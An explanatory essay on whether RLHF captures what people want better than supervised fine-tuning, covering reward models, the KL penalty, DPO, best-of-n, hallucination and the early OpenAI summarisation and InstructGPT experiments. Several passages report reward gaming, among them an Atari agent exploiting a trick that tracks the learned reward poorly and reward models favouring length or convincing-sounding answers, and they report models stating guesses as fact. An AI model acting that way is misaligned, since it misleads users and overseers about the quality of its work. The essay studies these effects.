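# Does reinforcement learning from human feedback capture what people want better than fixed supervised data?

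## How does a model learn from example answers, and how from rankings?

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling procedure picks one. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text so that its probabilities match what people have written. This makes it good at continuing documents but not at doing what a user asks, because a question on a web page may plausibly be followed by another question or a wrong answer.

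Developers close this gap with further training on human judgements. Some of these judgements are demonstrations, which are example answers to prompts that people write or choose for the model to imitate. Others are comparisons, in which a person (a rater) marks the better of two outputs for the same prompt. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on demonstrations. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains on comparisons, usually after a round of SFT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early use of RLHF, OpenAI's InstructGPT. Whether RLHF brings a model closer to what people want than SFT on a fixed set of example answers depends a good deal on how each method works.

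### Training on example answers

In an earlier OpenAI project, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man says he is nervous about his first ever date, a bike ride to the beach the next day, and asks for tips. The post is the prompt, and the one-line summary he wrote of it is the demonstration.

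SFT raises the probability that the model gives to the demonstration. Write x for the prompt, y for the demonstration and p(y | x) for the probability that the model would produce y in answer to x. The quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log p(y | x)

Because the model generates text one token at a time, this loss is a sum with one term per token. A token the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one it gave a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so the largest corrections go to the tokens in the demonstration that the model rated least likely. The training software adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over the dataset, which in this project came from about 123,000 posts.

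During supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the software gives the model the demonstration up to each position and scores its prediction of the next token. The model never writes a summary of its own, and the loss is computed only from the demonstration. Making the demonstration more probable makes other possible summaries less probable overall, but the loss doesn't distinguish the good ones from the bad.

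### From comparisons to a score

In the SFT model's summary of this post (B), the poster has a date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring. Summary A adds that this is his first ever date and that he is nervous. If a rater prefers A to B, that is one comparison. A ranking of several outputs is a set of these comparisons, one for each pair. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine outputs at a time, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt.

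To train on such data, developers need a link between comparisons and a numerical score. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that every output has a score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of r(A) minus r(B). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%.

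Nobody observes r directly, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to estimate it. Stiennon and colleagues took a copy of the SFT model and added a layer that outputs a single score for a post and its summary. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. If the rater chose A and the reward model scores A half a point above B, that probability is 62% and the loss is 0.47. If the model instead scores A half a point below B, the loss is 0.97.

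Adding ten points to every score changes none of these probabilities. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, conclude that comparisons can identify only differences in reward, not its absolute level. Stiennon and colleagues therefore set the zero point by convention, at the average score of the human-written summaries. Lambert points out in a textbook, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the chosen output is only better than the alternatives the rater saw, and all of them may be wrong.

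The Bradley–Terry formula also assumes that a rater's choice reflects some underlying value plus random noise. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people depart from their best choice in systematic ways, for instance when the framing of a question sways them. A reward model based on the formula has no separate term for such biases, so they become part of the score.

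### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

The last stage of RLHF starts from the SFT model and trains it to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the complete answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO in both OpenAI projects) adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The process then repeats with new answers from the slightly altered model. No person reads these answers. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model, and another 31,000, with no human labels, for reinforcement learning.

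Left to itself this procedure would chase the reward model's mistakes. Developers guard against that by keeping a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and charging the model in training for moving away from it. With q(y | x) for the reference model's probability of an output, each output earns

r(x, y) − β log [p(y | x) / q(y | x)]

and training maximises the average of this over the model's own outputs. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the whole second term is the KL penalty. The number β sets its price. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for it: it keeps the model from collapsing onto a single type of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to those on which the reward model trained, where its scores deserve some trust.

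This objective has an exact solution. The best possible model under it gives each output the probability

p(y | x) ∝ q(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to", since the probabilities must still add up to one. So RLHF, done perfectly, takes the reference model's distribution over answers and reweights it by reward. Suppose the SFT model could write only the two beach summaries, B with probability 80% and A with 20%, and suppose A scores one point higher. With β at 1, A's share rises to about 40%. With β at 0.5 it rises to 65%, and with β at 0.1 to more than 99.9%. A low β thus turns a mild preference among raters (one point is a 73% preference) into near certainty in the model's behaviour. An output to which the reference model gave zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward, which is one reason why the quality of the SFT model matters even to people who care only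 about the RLHF stage.

### Two other ways to use the same comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) rearranges the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the best model. The reward equals β log [p(y | x) / q(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, so that term cancels, leaving a loss that developers can compute from the language model's own probabilities. Training then works much like SFT, on a stored list of pairs, and the model generates nothing during training. Each step raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the other, and the step is larger for pairs that the model currently has in the wrong order. DPO, RLHF and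 other methods that train on comparisons are together called preference tuning.

Best-of-n keeps the reward model but skips training the language model. It samples n answers to a prompt from the reference model and returns the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that its win rate against the reference model (the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers its output) is at most n/(n + 1) when the reward model is the judge, or 80% for four samples and 94% for sixteen. They also proved that its KL divergence from the reference model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which earlier papers had taken for the exact value. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) adds that hardly any other method could win more often at the same KL divergence. Best-of-n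 has to generate n samples for every answer it returns, but developers can avoid this by fine-tuning the model on the winning samples, as Meta did for Llama 2.

### Four things a user can want

All these methods aim at "what people want", which can mean several things. Suppose a student asks a model to improve the flow of her essay. Her literal instruction permits almost any rewriting, but her intent, including what she leaves unsaid, is narrower. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic intends for its Claude models, uses this example and notes that such a user probably does not want radical changes to the content. If someone then shows her two edited versions and asks her to choose, she might state a preference for the more elegant one. A week later, she may notice that it lost a qualification her argument needed and, on reflection, prefer the other.

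In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) similarly distinguishes possible targets for AI: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests, and moral values. Raters' judgments are closest to stated preferences, since raters answer a direct question rather than act in their own lives.

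Preference after reflection is the hardest of the four to define. Gabriel's version is hypothetical, whereas *Constructive Alignment* (2026) asks whether a person looking back from a later time endorses how things went. It accepts that the answer depends on which later time one picks. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) holds that people form their preferences in unfamiliar situations by reflecting. If so, people asked for a quick comparison may not yet have a settled preference to record.

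In practice there is a further gap, because the rater is usually not the user. Ouyang and colleagues asked their raters to infer the intent of whoever wrote the prompt, and acknowledged that this inference could differ from what the user meant. The same people wrote the demonstrations, so both kinds of data record their guesses about what the user wanted, either as a written answer or as a choice between existing answers.

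### What RLHF changes relative to SFT

RLHF differs from SFT in three ways. It uses human comparisons rather than demonstrations. It trains the model to maximize a reward with a KL penalty, rather than the likelihood of given text. Its reinforcement learning stage also uses outputs sampled from the model during training (on-policy data), whereas SFT uses a dataset fixed in advance. Developers usually make these changes together, but they can make them separately.

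| Method | Human judgement | Training objective | Text the model learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Demonstrations | Likelihood of the demonstration | Fixed dataset |
| SFT on the preferred output of each pair | Comparisons | Likelihood of the preferred output | Fixed dataset |
| DPO on old pairs | Comparisons | Implicit reward, preferred output against the other | Fixed dataset |
| SFT on best-of-n winners | Comparisons, through a reward model | Likelihood of the winner | Samples from the starting model |
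| RLHF | Comparisons, through a reward model | Reward minus KL penalty | Fresh samples throughout training |

DPO on old data replaces demonstrations with comparisons and likelihood with a reward objective, but the model still learns from a fixed list of texts, which quite different models may have written. Researchers call this offline training. Online training scores fresh outputs as the model changes, and DPO can also run online if a reward model or a rater keeps labelling new pairs.

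Lambert notes that people call comparison data "on-policy" when the outputs come from the current family of models, though the term strictly requires outputs from the very latest version. Most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT were between outputs from SFT models, so the reward model had learned mainly from an earlier stage's answers when it scored new ones during reinforcement learning.

There is a theoretical reason to separate the effect of the training objective from the effect of where the text comes from. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that offline training on comparisons and two-stage RLHF produce the same model under idealised conditions, chiefly that optimisation is exact and that the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of reward functions. The fresh outputs sampled in online training add no information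 from people. If online training does better on the same comparisons, the reason must be some way in which real training departs from those conditions.

Comparing RLHF with SFT therefore involves several questions. One is whether comparisons work better than demonstrations when people spend the same effort on each. Another is whether training with a reward objective makes better use of a given set of comparisons than imitating the preferred answers. A third is whether fresh outputs work better than stored ones, all else equal. The most common experiment doesn't answer any of these cleanly, because it trains an SFT model further with RLHF and compares the result with the original SFT model.

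## Why might rankings convey something that example answers miss?

Researchers have offered several reasons why a model might learn more from rankings than from demonstrations about what people want. Some concern what people can provide and others concern the loss function, so one can hold where another doesn't.

### Judging can be easier than doing

People can often recognise good work that they could not produce. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this ability to train simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted one robot, a single jointed leg called Hopper, to do backflips. To demonstrate a backflip in a form the robot could copy, a person would have to set the force at every joint, moment by moment.

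Instead, the researchers watched pairs of video clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and picked the clip that came closer to a backflip. They fitted a reward model to these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, and a reinforcement learning algorithm used the model's scores to train the robot. They then compared new clips of the improved robot. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do repeated backflips and land upright. On other tasks in the project, contractors took an average of three to five seconds per comparison.

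So comparisons can work where demonstrations are impractical. The backflip example isn't evidence that they work better where people can provide both. A backflip can also be demonstrated. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) describes a way to teach it to a simulated robot from one video, although the method still needed 350 human annotations.

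How much easier it is to judge text than to write it depends on the task. Most people can write a usable summary of a Reddit post, but few can write a good sonnet. Some things are also hard to judge. When Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train an agent to play the Atari game Q*bert, it never learned to beat the first level, and they suspect that short clips of the game are confusing to evaluate. A rater who knows no medicine has a similar problem when choosing between two medical answers.

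### Equal losses for unequal mistakes

Another argument, from Stiennon and colleagues, is that the SFT loss does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice among synonyms. Suppose a demonstration for the post about the beach date says the couple are "cycling" there. At that word, one model splits its probability evenly between "cycling" and "biking", and another between "cycling" and "driving". Both give the demonstrated word a probability of 0.5 and incur a loss of 0.69, although the second would mislead readers half the time.

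Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) penalises a model for wording a good answer differently from the demonstration. In the online note *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Yoav Goldberg (2023) finds this complaint intuitive but unconvincing, since SFT works well in practice. Over many demonstrations the penalty does little damage, because the model learns to use each synonym about as often as people do, but it also learns to make errors at about the same rate as people. Stiennon and colleagues list this as a separate fault, noting that the loss rewards a model for putting probability on every demonstration, including the poor ones.

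Suppose half of the demonstrations for a prompt give answer A, 30% give answer B and 20% give answer C. A and B are sound, but C contains an invented fact. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these shares, so a model trained perfectly with SFT produces C 20% of the time.

Now suppose that raters prefer A to C and B to C 90% of the time, and have no preference between A and B. A 90% preference means odds of 9 to 1, which the Bradley–Terry formula turns into a reward gap of ln 9, or about 2.2. With the SFT model as the reference model, the exact solution for RLHF multiplies the weight of A and B, relative to C, by e^(ln 9/β). With β at 1 that factor is 9, and

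p(C) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 9) = 2.7%

With β at 0.5 the factor is 81.

| | A | B | C (invented fact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| RLHF, β = 1 | 60.8% | 36.5% | 2.7% |
| RLHF, β = 0.5 | 62.3% | 37.4% | 0.3% |

The ratio of A to B stays at 5 to 3 throughout. The model stops making the error without being pushed toward one of the answers that raters like equally well.

The example slightly overstates RLHF's advantage, because nobody has to sample from an SFT model in proportion to its probabilities. Stiennon and colleagues always took the most probable next token when they evaluated their models, because this worked better. If the three answers start with different words, this method gives A every time. But it fails when the bad answer is the most common one. If C made up 40% of the demonstrations, A 35% and B 25%, the method would give C every time, whereas RLHF with β at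 1 would cut C to 6.9%.

Only part of the improvement comes from the reward objective. Suppose developers drew pairs of answers from the original pool, asked raters to pick the better one in each pair, and ran SFT on the winners. C would win when it was paired with another copy of itself (4% of pairs) or when a rater preferred it to a sound answer (3.2%), so the new model would produce it 7.2% of the time. Developers who have the raters' judgements could therefore achieve most of the fall from 20% to 2.7%, in percentage points, with either objective.

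All of this assumes that raters notice the invented fact. If they choose at random between C and the others, C stays at 20%. If its confident detail leads them to prefer C 60% of the time, RLHF makes matters worse by raising C to 27% at a β of 1 and to 36% at 0.5.

### Learning what to avoid

Demonstrations show a model only what to do. Drawing on learning theory, Goldberg argues that feedback on the model's own answers is more powerful because it can also mark an answer as wrong. When a teacher chooses all the examples, a learner can end up with a false rule because the teacher omitted the cases that would refute it. The learner will discover the mistake if it can propose answers and ask whether they are right, and the teacher replies truthfully.

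For instance, many Reddit posters give their age. If every example summary repeats it, a model may learn that summaries must state an age, and more examples of the same kind will only reinforce this. A rater can correct the mistake by preferring a summary that leaves the age out.

How much this helps depends on which outputs people compare. Raters can reject a mistake only if it appears in a pair, so comparisons between other models' outputs may miss the faults of the model in training. Goldberg uses "reinforcement learning" broadly, for any method that relies on an external score. DPO lowers the probability of rejected outputs without reinforcement learning in the usual sense. His argument therefore supports collecting judgements of outputs rather than demonstrations, but it doesn't support choosing RLHF over DPO.

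### Doing better than the demonstrators

A model that imitates people perfectly can only be as good as they are. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, tried to get past this limit by ranking the demonstrations. Methods that infer a reward from demonstrations alone usually look for one under which the demonstrations are close to optimal. A reward of zero everywhere meets that condition for any set of demonstrations, but ranking just one demonstration above another rules it out.

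Their method is called T-REX. For each of eight Atari games, the researchers took 12 recordings of an artificial player at different stages of its training and ranked them by final score. They then fitted a reward model to thousands of pairs of excerpts, with the on-screen score masked, so that excerpts from higher-ranked recordings tended to receive more reward. A new player then practised for 50 million frames to maximise the learned reward. If that reward tracks what made the better recordings better, it should be higher still for play that surpasses the best recording, so the new player can learn to outperform them all.

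The new player outscored the best recording in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout, the best recording scored 32 and the new player averaged 221, while a method that imitated the same recordings averaged 13.

Some results were less encouraging. In Hero, the best recording scored 13,235 and the new player scored nothing. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner. The largest gain was in Q*bert, from 800 points to 32,346, but the learned reward tracked the true score poorly. The player found a repeatable trick, luring an enemy off the edge of the board, that appeared in none of the recordings. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the method captured what the demonstrator was trying to do.

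These rankings also came from the games' own scores, and summaries and essays have no such scores. When Brown and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rank the recordings instead, the workers' rankings matched the scores on 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and the new player beat the best recording in five of the eight games.

It is hard to say how much of the gain came from the rankings, because T-REX also lets the agent practise. GAIL, another comparison method, allows practice without rankings, and it beat the average demonstration in only one game. But GAIL is an imperfect control, because it and related methods do badly on Atari games even with near-optimal demonstrations. In language models, the KL penalty also stops RLHF from moving the model as far from its starting point as T-REX could move its agent. Even so, Stiennon and colleagues' raters preferred RLHF summaries to the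 human-written ones that had served as demonstrations.

### Demonstrations with facts the model lacks

Perhaps the most contested argument for RLHF concerns hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Leo Gao made an early version of it in a forum post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021). A person who knows something states it with confidence. A model that imitates the person but lacks the knowledge has to guess the missing part, and it states the guess with the same confidence.

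John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought the argument to a much wider audience in a 2023 talk at Berkeley. As The Decoder reported, he likened a pretrained model to a graph of connected facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads answers off the graph. Suppose a demonstration pairs a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer *Solo*. If the model has that fact, it learns to report it, but if the fact is missing, it learns to answer anyway. Goldberg, who follows Schulman here, writes that supervised training "teaches the model to lie", because the people who write demonstrations cannot see which facts the model has. Under reinforcement learning, the model gives its own answers, and made-up answers should score badly in the long run because most are wrong.

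Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the SFT half of this argument on PaLM 2-S, a Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked the pretrained model each of a large set of factual questions many times, using ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on equally sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on new questions.

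The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If the researchers stopped training when accuracy on separate development questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing them from the dataset made almost no difference. The harm came with longer training. After 50 passes through a dataset made up entirely of unknown facts, accuracy on questions that the pretrained model had reliably answered was 56%, compared with 96% at the early stopping point. A simple linear formula described test accuracy, in percent, quite well across the runs:

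accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the dataset made up of known facts the model has learned to reproduce, and u is the corresponding share of unknown facts it has learned to reproduce. Learning an unknown fact hurt about as much as learning a known fact helped.

Gekhman and colleagues read this as support for the idea that SFT on unfamiliar facts teaches models to give ungrounded answers. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, with a drop of about 15 percentage points, but they favour a different explanation. They trained models on invented facts about invented places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others with random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb42". The realistic names caused errors about real cities, while the random identifiers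 caused almost none, even with a million new facts. The names should not have mattered if SFT simply taught models to guess. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things.

This weakens Schulman's account of these errors but doesn't refute his main claim. Both experiments counted errors on questions the model could answer before fine-tuning, whereas Schulman was talking about questions it never could. For those, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding by Kang and colleagues that fits his account better. They found that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions the way the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data are answered.

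Ordinary demonstrations contain many facts that the model being trained can't reliably recall. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) checked about 3,500 crowd-written demonstrations against a small Qwen 3 model, which could consistently recall only 79% of the factual claims in them. They had another model rewrite the demonstrations without the claims it couldn't consistently recall. After SFT on the rewritten set, the share of the model's claims that were supported by evidence rose from 36% to 56% in biographies of 500 people, and from 77% to 84% in descriptions of 500 other real-world entities. Much of the gain came from the model being more cautious. It declined to write 252 of the biographies, compared with 4 after ordinary SFT, and the number of supported claims in the biographies fell by half.

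Developers can reduce the problem without leaving SFT. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to facts the model didn't know with "I don't know". On a dataset in which half the facts were unknown, the model then answered 59% of the questions, and its accuracy on those was 62%, up from 43% when it answered all of them. Wrong answers fell from 57% to 22% of all questions, and correct answers fell from 43% to 36%. Kaplan and colleagues changed the training objective, which requires no comparisons. They penalized the model for moving away from the output distribution of an earlier version of itself, much as the KL penalty does in RLHF, and this cut the drop in accuracy from 15 points to about 2.

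Comparisons can have the same problem. Gekhman and colleagues note that their findings may extend to DPO on stored pairs, since the preferred outputs may also contain facts the model lacks.

Whether RLHF reduces hallucination in practice is still debated, according to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026). A reader of Goldberg's note objected that InstructGPT's SFT models had hallucinated less than its RLHF models. Schulman himself had doubts about the usual reward model, which predicts which of two answers is better but gives no useful signal of how much more correct it is. Its raters also often lack the information to check a claim, so they end up approving, in his words, "what's convincing, what sounds right".

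A model will learn to admit ignorance only if its reward favours doing so. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on joint work with OpenAI researchers, argues that post-training encourages hallucination when it penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error, because a guess can then only help. If a correct answer instead scores 1, an error −1 and "I don't know" 0, guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. *TruthRL* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with a reward of this kind, which reduced wrong answers on several question-answering benchmarks. That reward depends on whether an answer is correct, but human comparisons would have the same effect only if raters ranked an honest "I don't know" above a plausible falsehood. The model also has to say "I don't know" before it can be rewarded for it, and Goldberg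 suggests teaching it to do so with some SFT first.

### How much information a comparison carries

There is also a general argument against rankings. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of human feedback as a choice from a set of options. The probability of choosing option c is

P(c) = e^(b·r(c)) / Σ e^(b·r(c′))

where the sum runs over all the options c′, and b measures how reliably the person picks the one with the highest reward. With two options and b equal to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. With a demonstration, the options are all the things that the person could have done instead. A comparison is thus evidence that one output is at least as good as one other, while a demonstration is evidence that it is at least as good as every alternative.

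Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach a goal across a room, preferably without walking on the rug. If a person compares a path over the rug with a path around it, and both end at the goal, we learn from their choice that the rug is bad, but we learn nothing about the goal. If the person instead demonstrates a path around the rug to the goal, we learn about both, because they could have stopped somewhere else.

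A choice between two outputs carries at most one bit of information. If the rater picks the wrong one 10% of the time, the limit falls to 0.53 bits. Ranking nine outputs yields 36 comparisons but at most 18.5 bits, because many follow from the others. Someone who writes the best of a million possible answers supplies about 20 bits.

That last figure is an upper limit, and real demonstrations may fall well short of it. Jeon and colleagues warn that nobody observes the options a demonstrator chose from, so a learner may assume the wrong ones. The writer may never have thought of the better answer or lacked the skill to write it. SFT also copies demonstrations without inferring a reward from them, although other methods do infer one.

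Still, rankings don't in principle carry more information than example answers. The case for them has to rest on the training objective, raters' ability to judge what they could not write, and cost. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36, for five hours' work at the US minimum wage. Those comparisons were of two-second clips, and comparing two long answers takes longer because the rater has to read both. Jeon and colleagues propose asking for whichever kind of feedback should be most informative next, taking into account what each kind costs. In their simulations, demonstrations worked better early on, when the learner knew little about the reward, and comparisons worked better later, for refining its estimate.

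## What did the first large experiments find?

Much of the early evidence that RLHF does better than supervised fine-tuning came from two OpenAI projects. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) compared the methods on a single task, summarising Reddit posts, and Ouyang and colleagues (2022) compared them on the varied prompts that OpenAI's customers submitted to its models.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

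Stiennon and colleagues started from about 3 million Reddit posts and kept those that came with the poster's own summary of 24 to 48 tokens, to limit variation in length. These summaries served as free demonstrations, written by people with no special skill in summarising.

The comparisons were much more expensive. The researchers hired contractors, trained them, and dismissed those who performed worst. Before seeing the post, a rater wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities. The rater then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confidently they preferred one summary to the other. The researchers took these steps because Ziegler and colleagues had found in 2019 that their raters' idea of a good summary differed from their own. This time, on a subset that both groups judged, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with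 each other 73%.

The work took thousands of hours and produced 64,832 comparisons. The summaries compared came from the original posters, SFT models, best-of-n sampling and earlier rounds of RLHF.

In the main test, raters chose between a model's summary and the poster's own. They preferred the model's summary 61% of the time when it came from an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters, and about 70% of the time when it came from one with 6.7 billion. For an SFT model ten times larger than the smaller RLHF model, the figure was 43%, so raters preferred the human summaries to those of a model trained to imitate them.

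Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage of the important points, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The RLHF models beat the SFT models on all four. The larger RLHF model got a perfect overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the SFT model of the same size and 23% for the posters. Coverage improved most. This is some evidence against the argument that RLHF helps mainly by penalising invented facts more than harmless changes of wording, because in that case we would expect accuracy to improve most.

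Coverage is also the quality that is easiest to improve by writing more, and the RLHF models wrote longer summaries. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted raters' choices from which systems had written the summaries and the ratio of their lengths. They then used it to estimate preferences between summaries of equal length. The larger RLHF model's win rate against the posters' own summaries fell by about 5 percentage points, to about 65%. Length explained about a third of its lead over the SFT model of the same size.

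It is unclear whether that third should count, since a summary that uses its full allowance may well be more useful. But the reward model favoured length more than people did. When contractors improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version about three-quarters of the time, while the reward model gave it the higher score less than two-thirds of the time.

### From Reddit to the news

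The researchers then had the models summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, without further training on news. Raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7. All the models here have 6.7 billion parameters.

| Summary | Average length in characters | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit posts | 127 | 4.41 |
| Pretrained model with examples in the prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
| RLHF on Reddit posts | 175 | 5.25 |
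| SFT on news articles | 300 | 5.40 |
| Highlights written by the news sites | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

A model trained with RLHF on Reddit posts summarized news articles almost as well as a model trained with SFT on news articles, and its summaries were little more than half as long. A model trained with SFT on Reddit posts summarized news articles slightly worse than the pretrained model did with a few examples in its prompt. So what the models learned from comparisons carried over to a new kind of text much better than what they learned from demonstrations.

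The last row makes the baseline look less impressive, though. Copying an article's first three sentences scored higher than every model and the human-written highlights, and the researchers estimated that it would still have scored slightly higher than the highlights at the same length. They looked at 20 cases in which raters strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13, the highlights left out a key point, and in 10 they contained information that wasn't in the article. The news sites had written the highlights to go with an article, not to replace it. An SFT model trained on them learned to imitate flawed examples, so a poor score may reflect the examples more than the method.

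### Probability as a judge of quality

Stiennon and colleagues also tested whether the SFT model's probabilities predicted which of two summaries was better. For pairs of summaries written by the same model, they counted how often a rater preferred the one with the higher log probability. They did the same with the reward model's scores. Random guessing would match the rater's choice half the time.

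| Model that wrote both summaries | SFT log probability agrees with rater | Reward model agrees with rater | Another rater agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 1.3 billion parameters | 62% | 71% | 69% |
| SFT, 6.7 billion parameters | 54% | 70% | 71% |
| RLHF, 6.7 billion parameters | 47% | 62% | 60% |

(The log probabilities and reward scores both come from models with 6.7 billion parameters.)

This is more direct evidence about the training objective than the win rates are. The probability that SFT maximizes gives some information about quality when the summaries come from a small SFT model, but none when they come from the RLHF model. Using a larger SFT model to compute the probabilities did not reliably help.

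Length complicates this result too. Every extra token lowers a summary's log probability, so longer summaries tend to score worse. Among the RLHF model's pairs, the longer summary had the higher log probability only 30% of the time, but raters preferred it 56% of the time. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from length rather than content. SFT might have done better if the test had divided each log probability by the number of tokens.

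### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues applied the same method to general requests. Nearly half of the customers' prompts asked for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement, while 12% were open questions and 11% asked for ideas. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. The researchers chose them with a screening test that checked, among other things, whether they ranked outputs as the researchers did and could write good answers to sensitive prompts.

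The researchers trained versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They compared RLHF with SFT, with plain GPT-3, and with GPT-3 given a prefix of worked examples to show it how to respond. Two of the researchers each spent an hour searching for the best prefix, and the team used the one that led to the highest reward model score.

Raters most liked InstructGPT, the model trained with RLHF, followed by the SFT model, GPT-3 with the prefix, and plain GPT-3. At 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to GPT-3 with the prefix 71% of the time.

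The project's most famous result is that raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This is little evidence about whether RLHF works better than SFT, because that GPT-3 had received no fine-tuning. In the relevant comparison, between models of equal size, the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the SFT model 73% of the time. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the post that announced the models, also charts quality ratings at all three sizes and describes InstructGPT's ratings as much higher than those of the SFT models.

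### A million examples of the wrong tasks

Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. They trained each version on about a million examples, nearly 80 times as many as the contractors had written. Raters preferred the FLAN version to the SFT model in only 30% of comparisons, and the T0 version in only 27%. They preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time.

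The researchers attributed this mainly to the choice of tasks. Public collections are weighted towards tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of customers' requests. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

The model trained on the contractors' demonstrations won 70% of comparisons with the model trained on FLAN. Adding RLHF produced a model that won 73% of comparisons with the one trained only on the contractors' demonstrations. By this measure, the choice of demonstrations can make about as much difference as whether a developer uses RLHF.

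These percentages only roughly measure how far apart the models are. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, InstructGPT's lead over SFT and SFT's lead over FLAN would mean that InstructGPT beats FLAN 87% of the time, but the observed rate was 78%.

### New raters

A model trained on the judgements of 40 people might learn their quirks. To check, Ouyang and colleagues hired another group of raters from the same agencies, without giving them the screening test. These raters had produced none of the training data, but they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters.

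The researchers also divided the original contractors into five groups and trained reward models on the comparisons from four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the four training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the fifth group with 69.6%. So most of what a reward model learns from one set of contractors applies to another. But the new raters came from the same labour market and also judged the outputs as paid work for OpenAI, so their agreement is weaker evidence of what the wider public would prefer.

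### When a worse loss gives a better model

During SFT, developers usually hold back some demonstrations and measure the model's loss on them. When this validation loss starts to rise, they take it as a sign that the model is memorising its training data, and they stop. In the InstructGPT project, the validation loss began to rise after one pass through the demonstrations, but with further passes the models received higher scores from the reward model and better ratings from people. The researchers trained for 16 passes and chose the final SFT models by reward model score.

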